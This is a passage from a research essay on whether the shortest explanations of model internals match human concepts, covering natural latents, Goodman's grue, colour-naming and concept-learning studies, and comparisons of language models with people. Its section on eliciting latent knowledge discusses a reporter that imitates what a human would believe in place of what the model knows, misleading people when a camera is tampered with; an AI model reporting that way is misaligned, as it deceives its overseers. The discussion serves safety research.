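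In *Research directions in condensation*, a later survey of open problems, Eisenstat explains when individual concepts should still match. They must be well separated, meaning that they help to answer substantially different sets of questions. A tree and one of its branches are hard to separate in a picture because the branch is part of the tree's shape. Without separation, a small group of concepts in one code determines each concept in the other. For example, if two people summarise a random walk by recording its position at different times, no entry in one summary exactly matches an entry in the other, but a few entries from one allow a good estimate of each entry in the other. If the concepts of models and people are related in this way, a model's concept might have no matching English word and need a short phrase instead.

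The version based on programs also has a gap. In *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting*, Gillen considers a string of random bits in which 70% are ones. A thousand of these bits compress to about 881, but storing each one separately takes at least a thousand, because a notebook can't hold less than one bit. The code must either leave out the fact that 70% are ones or combine bits into groups, which means reading more to answer an individual question. Eisenstat may have a fix in which the shared notebook provides probabilities for the others.

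A larger limitation is that the theorem applies only when both codes answer the same questions. Demski notes that dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame. A model trained to predict the next token and a person cooking dinner may need to look up quite different things.

### Shortness depends on the language

Every length so far assumes a language for the descriptions. The invariance theorem limits how much the choice can matter. If $U$ and $V$ are two programming languages that can each express any computation, there is a constant $c$ such that

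$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c \quad \text{for every } x$$

The proof is that an interpreter for $V$, written in $U$, followed by the shortest program for $x$ in $V$, is a program for $x$ in $U$. The constant is the length of the interpreter, which doesn't depend on $x$. Swapping $U$ and $V$ gives another constant for the opposite direction.

The constants hardly matter for a very long $x$, but they can easily be larger than the differences between the explanations that researchers compare. If one explanation is $g$ bits shorter than another in $U$, it is guaranteed to be shorter in $V$ only if $g$ is larger than the two constants combined. An interpreter may take thousands of bits, while the invented word's competing definitions differed by less than a hundred. As in the earlier example with an added dictionary entry, a change of vocabulary alone can reverse a ranking.

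More data helps us choose between explanations only when they make different mistakes on it. In the 1950s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman gave an example where they don't. He called a thing "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two rules make different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date.

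Length is a reason to prefer "green" to "grue" only in a language that already contains "green". For people who grew up with "grue" and with "bleen", which swaps the two colours, "grue" would be one simple word, and "green" would mean "grue if examined before the date, and otherwise bleen".

Natural latents don't fully solve this. A short program can convert a description of emeralds based on "green" into one based on "grue", using only the date and an instruction to switch. If the allowed error is larger than the length of that program, the two count as the same concept under the theorem, although they lead to opposite predictions about later emeralds. Agreement up to a short program lets two agents translate descriptions of what they have already seen, but it doesn't ensure that they will extend a concept to new cases in the same way.

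One reasonable reply is that colour is connected to wavelengths, chemistry and eyesight, so a speaker of "grue" would have to either rewrite much of physics or add many exceptions. The more explanations use a concept, the more complications an odd boundary creates. This argument favours ordinary concepts that are connected to a lot of other knowledge, but it applies only weakly to a narrow feature in one layer of a model.

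### Predicting the human instead of reporting the truth

A short explanation can also be in human terms and still be wrong about the model. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond. Its predictor forecasts what the security camera will show. Developers add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to know the answer.

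The developers hope to get a direct translator, a reporter that finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into words. But they might get a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe. The two reporters give the same answers in training, just as "green" and "grue" fit the same past observations. They differ when a thief tampers with the camera so well that nobody watching could tell, which is when the developers most need the truth.

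Whether the translator or the simulator is shorter may depend on how much the predictor's concepts differ from human ones. When they are similar, the translator seems shorter, because it only needs to specify how the predictor represents each human concept, while the simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. But if the predictor works with molecules, atoms or fields instead of solid objects, the translator may have to be longer to relate these to human concepts. The simulator's length depends only on how people think, so it could eventually be the shorter of the two.

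Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The predictor tracks every cell. People in this world see only how many cells are on in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they think in terms of objects that stay still, flicker or move. The translator has to store the exact pattern of cells behind each kind of object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. The simulator only has to store how the objects behave, so its length grows more slowly. This comparison assumes that large patterns have no short description, but a very regular pattern might have one.

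Christiano and colleagues don't predict that this will happen. They look for training methods that work in the worst case, so for them one consistent example of failure is enough to reject a method. They admit that the example of ever deeper physics isn't particularly realistic, but they think translation may already be complicated for existing neural networks.

Human mistakes in the training labels also favour the simulator, which reproduces them. A translator doesn't, so a two-part code that uses it needs extra bits to correct each one. Language models have already learned to predict what people write, so a simulator could also reuse that knowledge instead of storing it again. The linear probes that reported Alice's opinion show on a small scale that a search can find a person's belief instead of the truth.

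A good predictor may well contain one variable for a diamond and another for what people believe about it, and the natural latents theorem gives no reason for a reporter to read one rather than the other. A defender of natural latents could argue that a good predictor should represent the diamond compactly, because its hardness, sparkle and value are all evidence of the same object, and that a variable capturing what they share would be easy to translate. But human beliefs are redundant in the same way, since people reveal them in what they say, write and do.

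### Attempts to make compression favour the truth

Christiano and colleagues considered limiting a reporter's computing time as well as its length. A translator can look up what the predictor has already computed, while a simulator has to compute a person's whole view of the scene. The time limit helps only if the training questions require enough human reasoning to make simulation slow, and they couldn't rule out cases where the questions require too little.

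They also proposed using consistency to shorten the reporter. It could store a few facts about diamonds, such as that they are rare, hard and sparkly, and search the predictor for something that fits, instead of storing a full test for diamonds. A few facts may be enough to identify diamonds, whereas the simulator has to store everything people believe about them. This resembles Hänni's plan to find concepts by their relations and has a similar weakness. The search must exclude the simulator, whose answers also fit what people believe about diamonds, and it isn't clear that a simple rule can do this.

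In 2022, the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano worked, offered prizes for better ideas and received 197 proposals. The Center's *ELK prize results* describe one family of proposals that would compress the predictor's state before the reporter reads it. An extra model turns the state into a short summary $Z$, which must contain enough information to answer a large set of questions but not enough to reconstruct the video. A reporter that simulates a person needs the video to work out what that person would believe, so the hope was that without it, answering honestly would be the best remaining strategy.

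The Center's counterexample moves the simulator into the compressor, which uses the full state to work out which answers a person would give and how confidently, then encodes those answers as briefly as possible. This summary is shorter than an honest one because it leaves out everything in the predictor's state that means nothing to people. No one can reconstruct more of the video from it than the answers imply. The shortest summary therefore uses only human concepts, but it also repeats every mistake a person would make.

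The Center was less sure of this counterexample than of several others. The obvious way to build such a compressor is to list every possible world, which would take far too much computation, and there may be no method that needs much less. If there isn't, direct translation could be the best feasible compression. The Center expected a practical compressor to translate in some places and imitate people in others. Such a mixture would be hard to detect, because a check of a few answers might cover only those produced by translation.

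### Compressing into a language people can read

If an explanation's length depends on the language it is written in, researchers can choose a language that people already understand. Some researchers hope to compress a large body of data into a program in a language like Python, and then read the program to learn how the world works. Choosing such a language would build a preference for human concepts into the score.

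The main objection follows from the proof of the invariance theorem. A compressor can begin by defining a more convenient language in Python and then write the rest in that language. If the definition takes a million bits but makes the description of a ten-billion-bit dataset 1% shorter, it saves a hundred million bits, so the shortest program will include it. People could understand the first few pages but not the rest.

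Supporters of the plan answer that the new language must also have a short definition, starting from Python. An opaque neural network would be a poor choice because each of its parameters adds to the length. The shortest definition should be a chain of small steps that build on one another, like the chapters of a textbook. A reader could trace any unfamiliar term back to Python and then work forward again.

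A description of a neural network can be much shorter than a list of its parameters. A program can specify the network's structure and training procedure, and a decoder can then train the network on whatever data it has already recovered. The result would be a readable program of a few pages that runs an unreadable network, which is roughly what interpretability researchers already have.

Critics also point out that a readable language doesn't make every program in it readable, and that very short programs are often the hardest to follow. Supporters partly accept this, but they assume the world itself can be understood in small steps, citing how people understand a body in terms of organs, tissues and cells. But people also speak grammatically and choose promising research projects without being able to explain how, so some human knowledge is in a form its owner can't read.

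A language too weak to define new terms would prevent the trick. The restricted notation that Boggust and colleagues designed for sparse autoencoder features comes close, since its set of constructs is fixed. But it can't express concepts its designers didn't anticipate, which are the ones a new vocabulary was supposed to capture.

### What experiments on language models can test

No experiment can show that an explanation is the shortest possible, because no program can calculate $K(x)$, the length of the shortest description of $x$, in general. Researchers can only show that an explanation isn't the shortest, by finding a shorter one. They can also score the same candidate explanations in several description languages, for example by using different language models to measure their probability. If the ranking changes with the language, brevity is weak evidence for whichever explanation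 ranks first.

The conditions for a natural latent are easier to check, because language models assign probabilities to text. To test whether a topic mediates between two paragraphs, a researcher could measure how much better the model predicts the second paragraph when given both the topic and the first paragraph than when given the topic alone. The average gain in log-probability is the term $I(x_1; x_2 \mid \Lambda)$ in the inequality above. To test redundancy, the researcher could train separate probes to recover the topic from each paragraph's activations. If a human concept passed both tests with small errors, any other variable that also passed would be nearly equivalent to it.

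Researchers could also test whether reporters translate or simulate by training them on labels with known human mistakes and checking whether they repeat the same kind of mistake on new questions. Repeating the test on increasingly large models would show whether simulation becomes more common as the model's knowledge moves further from ours. Little simulation would be encouraging about the models tested, but it couldn't rule out the worst case for later ones.

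Kirchner has begun to test condensation. He took features from several small models, including GPT-2 small, and worked out which words in a short text each feature was about. He then compared sparse autoencoders with PCA and random directions by how much effort it took to look up words. On artificial data with known concepts, the autoencoder achieved 86% of the possible reduction. It also did best on the openings of children's stories, where its top feature responded to "once upon a time there was a". On random text from the web, no method reduced the effort noticeably.

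In another test, GPT-2 was given five random words followed by a repeat of the first, and had to continue with the second. Each method had to store which of 50 words came first, using only four yes-or-no features, and PCA did best. The autoencoder's features were easy to describe, such as "the first word is gym", but each applied to only 2% of the texts, so four of them carry about 0.56 bits. PCA's features each covered roughly 20% of the words, with no obvious theme, and four of them can carry up to 2.9 bits. People would find these more efficient features harder to name. A code that could store one variable with 50 values would avoid the problem, because that variable is easy to describe as "the first word".

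These experiments compare methods by their scores, and don't test Eisenstat's theorem that good codes agree. Kirchner suggests training two autoencoders from different seeds and checking whether their concepts match. Studies that trained sparse dictionaries from different seeds compared entries one by one, but the theorem is about bundles of concepts and covers only codes that score well. A fair test would compare bundles and check whether they agree more as the scores improve.

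## How human concepts compare with the most compressed ones

To test whether human concepts are close to the shortest descriptions, psychologists have measured whether people learn concepts with short definitions more easily and whether a language's words divide up the world efficiently. People do learn short rules more easily, and colour words are close to an efficient compromise. But both results depend on a description language or a scale of similarity that suits people.

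### Short rules are easier to learn

In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, Feldman (2000) showed people pictures of amoebas that differed in three or four yes-or-no features, such as the size and shading of their nuclei. Each concept was an invented species. Participants saw all the members and non-members on one screen for 10 to 20 seconds, then classified every amoeba from memory. Feldman measured a concept's complexity as the number of feature terms in the shortest formula that defines it using only "and", "or" and "not". "Large and dark, or large and light" has complexity 1 because it reduces to "large", while "large and dark, or small and light" has complexity 4 because it can't be reduced.

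Across 41 kinds of concept and 215 participants, accuracy fell as the formulas got longer. People also did better when the species was the smaller of the two groups. Together, these two factors explained about half the variation in accuracy. The second factor doesn't depend on length, because a rule and its opposite have equally long formulas.

Six of the 41 kinds come from a 1961 study by Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins. Each uses three features to divide eight objects into two groups of four.

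| Type | Difficulty for people | Length according to Feldman | Shortest length |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | easiest | 1 | 1 |
| II | second easiest | 4 | 4 |
| III | about equal to IV and V | 6 | 4 |
| IV | about equal to III and V | 6 | 5 |
| V | about equal to III and IV | 6 | 6 |
| VI | hardest | 10 | 10 |

The lengths predict the general trend in difficulty but not the exact order, contrary to what Feldman says. Feldman's lengths came from an approximate method, and two of the rules have shorter formulas. If the features are *a*, *b* and *c*, type III is "neither *a* nor *c*, or *c* without *b*", which has four terms. That makes it as long as type II, although people find type II easier.

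The choice of language matters even more. Type VI is the rule "an even number of the features are present", which is short in English but is the hardest type for people to learn from examples. If Feldman's language had a symbol for "exactly one of these two", type VI would need only three terms, fewer than type III or IV, which people find easier. Length therefore predicts difficulty only in a suitable language.

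Language models have a similar preference for short rules. *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (2024) gave several models labelled examples of invented numerical concepts, and the models did better on concepts with shorter formulas. In *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025), GPT-4 saw examples that fitted both "copy the first digit" and "take the majority of three particular digits". It applied the first rule to new cases, although it could learn the second when the examples required it. These results are encouraging for searches for short rules, but the researchers wrote the rules in both experiments.

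### When the best definition is too broad

Most everyday concepts don't consist of yes-or-no features. In *Categorization Under Complexity*, Fass and Feldman (2002) therefore had 14 people play a video game in which they had to tell allied spaceships from enemy ones by two continuous measurements, the height of a tube and the radius of a pod. The researchers divided the range of possible ships into a four-by-four grid and assigned the ships in four of the squares to one side. Each person played twelve five-minute games, each with a different arrangement of squares.

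Fass and Feldman measured a category's complexity with a two-part code that defines categories using rectangles. For example, when the four squares form a single block, naming the block means choosing one of ten rectangle shapes and one of nine positions, which takes $\log_2 90 \approx 6.49$ bits. Saying that the category fills the whole block takes another 1.58 bits, for a total of 8.08. The most scattered arrangement took 28.15 bits. People performed worse as the total rose, and complexity explained 38% of the variation in their performance.

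For most of the arrangements, the definition with the lowest total was broader than the true category. Naming a large rectangle and then specifying which squares inside it belonged took a shorter description than defining the category exactly. A search that returned the definition without the corrections would therefore give a coarser concept than the one people were trying to learn.

Fass and Feldman also used the best definition at each moment to predict a player's next decision. The correlations ranged from 0.05 to 0.51 across the twelve arrangements. Description length therefore predicts fairly well which categories people find hard, but less well what they think the category is.

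### Colour words and the price of a distinction

People developed the colour words of their languages themselves, whereas researchers choose the concepts used in learning experiments. *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) used data from 110 languages of non-industrialised societies, plus American English. Speakers of each language had named the same 330 colour chips.

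A vocabulary with few colour words is simple but tells a listener little about which colour the speaker means. Zaslavsky and colleagues measure this compromise with the information bottleneck, a formula that an efficient vocabulary makes as small as possible:

$$I(M;W) - \beta\, I(W;Y)$$

Here $M$ is the speaker's intended meaning, $W$ is the word and $Y$ is the colour. The first term, complexity, is the number of bits the word preserves about the intended meaning. The second, informativeness, is the number of bits the word gives the listener about the colour. The constant $\beta$ is the weight on informativeness, so a high $\beta$ corresponds to a low weight λ on length in the general search formula.

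Some invented numbers show how much depends on $\beta$. The last three columns give the value of the formula, where lower is better.

| Vocabulary | Complexity | Informativeness | β = 1 | β = 1.5 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 |
| Two words | 1 | 0.9 | 0.10 | **−0.35** | −0.80 |
| Four words | 2 | 1.5 | 0.50 | −0.25 | **−1.00** |

Each vocabulary is the best one for a particular value of $\beta$. The most compressed vocabulary has one word for all colours, and the most informative has a separate word for each chip.

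Zaslavsky and colleagues chose the $\beta$ that best fit each language and found that all the languages were close to the theoretical limit. The average deviation from it was 0.18, compared with 0.70 under an earlier theory that measured complexity by the number of common colour words. The boundaries between colours also resembled those of the ideal vocabularies, with an average distance of 0.18 (0 means identical), compared with 0.47 under the earlier theory.

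This is good evidence that human colour categories are efficient, but efficient categories aren't necessarily the shortest possible. Languages with different numbers of colour words can all be efficient, each at its own value of $\beta$. Someone searching for human concepts who knew only that they are efficient would still have to choose a value of $\beta$.

The calculation also uses information about people. It measures the similarity of colours on a scale based on human vision, and it uses the naming data to estimate how often people need to refer to each colour. Zaslavsky and colleagues checked the results on languages they had left out of that estimate, so the fit isn't circular. But the calculation finds the ideal vocabulary for speakers with human eyes and human needs. A search that measures similarity by distances between a model's activations could find an equally efficient vocabulary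 with different boundaries.

Other work suggests why languages don't shrink to a single word. In Carr (2019), *Induction and interaction in the evolution of language and conceptual structure*, people learned invented category systems and passed them on to new learners. Learning alone made the systems simpler until they lost useful distinctions, but the loss stopped when people also had to use the words to communicate. Similarly, in Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, neural networks developed human-like colour vocabularies most clearly when they both learned from one another and communicated.

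Efficient colour naming doesn't seem to require a human brain. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, trained networks to play a game in which one told another which colour it meant. Their vocabularies balanced complexity and accuracy much as human languages do, provided that the networks communicated in discrete symbols. A search for explanations has an accuracy score in place of a listener, so it can drop any distinction that the score doesn't test.

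### Which parts of an object get a name

Colours vary continuously, but many concepts are built from other concepts, as a house is built from walls and windows. In *Identifying concept libraries from language about object structure* (2022), Wong, McCarthy and colleagues tested which level of detail people prefer when describing objects. They generated 2,000 objects in eight categories, such as furniture, vehicles, bridges and castles, and asked 465 people to write step-by-step instructions for drawing or building them.

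Every object also had a computer program that could draw it. Wong and colleagues wrote each program in four ways, each with a different library of concepts. The smallest library had only lines or blocks, and each of the others added larger parts, up to ones as specific as a hexagon with an inner ring of holes. They then used a simple translation model to measure how well the concepts in each program predicted the words people had used for that object.

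In most categories, the best predictions came from the intermediate libraries, which contain parts such as wheels and windows. These also tended to have the lowest cost, which Wong and colleagues define as

$$\text{cost} = |\text{library}| + \text{average length of a program}$$

Larger libraries shorten the programs but contain more concepts. People seem to prefer parts that are large enough to save words and common enough to reuse. This is some of the best evidence that human concepts minimise description length, because it covers a whole vocabulary and uses people's own words.

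However, the result depends on how the formula weighs library size against program length. Suppose 20 extra concepts shorten every program by one step. The formula averages program lengths, so its total rises by 19. An ordinary two-part code would add up the lengths of all 250 programs in a category, so its total would fall by 230. It would therefore favour larger libraries, which might no longer match people's words. Wong and colleagues also wrote all four libraries themselves, based on how they had built the objects, so the experiment couldn't find a strange but efficient set of parts.

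### Whether language models compress more than people

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compares human categories with the representations of more than 40 models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. The human data come from three classic studies, published between 1973 and 1978, that cover 1,049 items in 34 categories and include ratings of how typical each item is of its category. An orange, for example, is a more typical fruit than a squash.

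The researchers sorted each model's representations of the items into clusters with k-means, a standard method that groups nearby points, and compared the clusters with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' best layers averaged about 0.55. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, at least as high as models a hundred times its size.

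The paper is less consistent about models' input embeddings. The main text gives an average agreement of about 0.45 for them, but the detailed results are much lower, at 0.16 to 0.27 for BERT-large and below 0.04 for Llama 3.1 70B. The broad agreement with human categories is therefore better supported for the later layers.

The models matched human judgments of typicality less well. Shani and colleagues tested whether items that people rated as more typical of a category had representations more similar to that of the category's name. The correlation was below 0.2 for most models. It was higher for older word embeddings, at 0.35 to 0.44 for Word2Vec.

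To compare efficiency, they scored each way of grouping the items by

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta\,\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c \in C}\sum_{i \in c}\lVert e_i - \bar e_c\rVert^2$$

where $X$ is the set of items, $C$ is the set of groups, $e_i$ is the representation of item $i$, and $\bar e_c$ is the average representation in group $c$. The first term measures how many bits the groups preserve about individual items. The second measures how widely the items in a group are spread out, which stands for lost meaning. With $\beta$ set to 1, the models' clusters always scored lower, and therefore better, than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" detail that helps them to reason flexibly.

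I think this conclusion is stronger than the evidence. K-means searches for the groups with the smallest spread, and spread is the second term of the score. People didn't choose their categories to minimise distances between a model's representations. If both are scored on those distances, the clusters have an advantage that is weak evidence of how people or models think.

For example, suppose a model places four animals along a line, with robin at 0, sparrow at 1, penguin at 9 and trout at 10, perhaps because penguins and trout both appear in texts about water.

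| Grouping | Complexity | Spread | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: robin, sparrow and penguin; trout | 0.81 | 12.17 | 12.98 |
| K-means: robin and sparrow; penguin and trout | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

K-means gets a much better score by grouping the penguin with the fish, even though its groups compress slightly less, preserving slightly more bits about the individual animals. The human grouping looks inefficient only because the distances come from the model. This may also explain why human categories look inefficient here but nearly ideal in the colour studies, which used distances based on human perception.

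The finding about typicality doesn't have this problem, but it shows only that one simple measure of similarity doesn't match people's ratings. The model could still represent typicality in another way, which a probe might find.

The closest thing to a reply is *Evolution and Compression in LLMs* (Imel and Zaslavsky, 2025), which asked 39 models to name the 330 colour chips. Many models used simpler vocabularies than English speakers do, but Gemini 2.0 and the largest Gemma 3 model came close to English. The researchers then gave models a few colours with random made-up names, had them name all the chips, and used a sample of the answers as examples for the next round. Over many rounds the vocabularies became more efficient, as they do when people do the same task. Most models ended up with very simple vocabularies, but Gemini 2.0 reproduced the range found among people.

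Imel and Zaslavsky's results partly support Shani and colleagues, because most of the models lost distinctions that people keep. But the results also show that not all language models do. Gemini 2.0, the most capable model Imel and Zaslavsky tested in this way, is now several generations old.

### Inferring a concept from its description

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, report much closer agreement between models and people. They used a reverse dictionary task, in which a model reads a description, such as "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky", and has to supply the word, in this case "moon". They studied the representation that the model forms from the description just before it names the concept.

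Llama 3 70B gave the exact word for a description 79.5% of the time with one worked example in the prompt, and 89.5% of the time with 24. When the only example paired the same description with a meaningless label, the model repeated that label. As the researchers added correct examples of other concepts, it increasingly gave the right word instead.

The relations among the model's representations resembled human judgments. The similarity between two words' representations had a correlation of 0.78 with people's similarity ratings, compared with 0.46 for a standard set of word embeddings. In another test, people picked the odd one out of three pictures. The model's representations predicted their choice 52.4% of the time, compared with 43.5% for the word embeddings and 33.3% by chance. Xu and colleagues also report a close match with patterns of activity in the human brain.

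Shani and colleagues also tested Llama 3 70B and found correlations with typicality of 0.16 or less. The two studies used different human judgments and obtained the model's representations differently. Shani and colleagues used the input embeddings or a bare sentence such as "This is a robin," while Xu and colleagues used a full description after a prompt with dozens of other concepts. A model can therefore look much more or less human depending on where and how researchers read its representations.

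Agreement between models and people in one respect can also hide differences in another. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026), 20 people and five models rated 766 words on ten dimensions of meaning. Larger models were more like people, but animacy stood out most from the other dimensions in the models' ratings, while space stood out most in people's.

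Models may also fail to mention details they can judge correctly. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) had 21 models rate nouns on 14 dimensions, and the best model's ratings correlated with people's at about 0.76, against an estimated ceiling of 0.87. The paper also asked models to list the properties of concepts freely. On the 93 words used in both tasks, models reached 78.4% of the human ceiling for ratings but only 31.8% for free lists.

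In a related result on word associations, *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) found that people gave an average of 38.4 different first responses to a word, while three open models gave 14.5, 6.8 and 1.4. Making the models' choices more random never raised these numbers to the human level.

This matters because most methods of searching for explanations have a language model write the candidates freely. The candidates may leave out details that the same model would recognise if asked about them, as when models could sort advice by an invented word but couldn't define it. A search could reduce this problem by first asking the model to rate a concept on many dimensions, then using the ratings to write candidates.

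### Choosing how much detail to keep

If human concepts include graded detail, such as how typical a bird is, a strong preference for short explanations may remove it. Suppose a feature responds to birds, and more strongly to the birds people find typical. "Birds" takes 10 bits to write, and "birds, especially small ones that fly and sing" takes 40. Across 100 animals, the longer description predicts the feature's strength better and saves 50 bits of corrections. That is more than the 30 extra bits it takes to write, but a strong enough preference for short explanations would still select "birds".

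The longer description wins when the weight λ on length is 1, because its 30 extra bits save 50, but "birds" wins when λ is 2. "Birds" also wins at any positive λ if the accuracy score checks only whether an animal activates the feature at all, as detection does. The concept the search returns therefore depends on both the weight on length and the choice of accuracy score.

However, the short description may not lose anything for a human reader. Someone who reads "birds" already expects a robin more than a penguin, so the description doesn't need to say which birds are typical. But if the feature has a different pattern, such as a stronger response to water birds, the reader will still imagine a robin, and a score that ignores the strength of the response won't reveal the mistake. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim see this danger in giving machine concepts familiar names.

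Achille and colleagues compared sentences by their descriptions and found that longer explanations aren't always more humanlike, either. The best weight probably depends on the concept and on what people want to do with it, just as languages differ in how many colours they name.

These studies measured how people learn categories and use words, or how models arrange and use concepts. None of them searched for an explanation of something inside a model. To test the consequences for explanations, researchers could build units whose strength follows human typicality ratings, as Singh and colleagues built units around known phrases. They could then run the same search with several weights on length. If the graded detail disappeared from the explanations while the accuracy score stayed high, the search would be returning a coarser concept than the human one. Repeating the test with units that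 follow a model's own ratings would show whether readers can tell the two kinds of unit apart.
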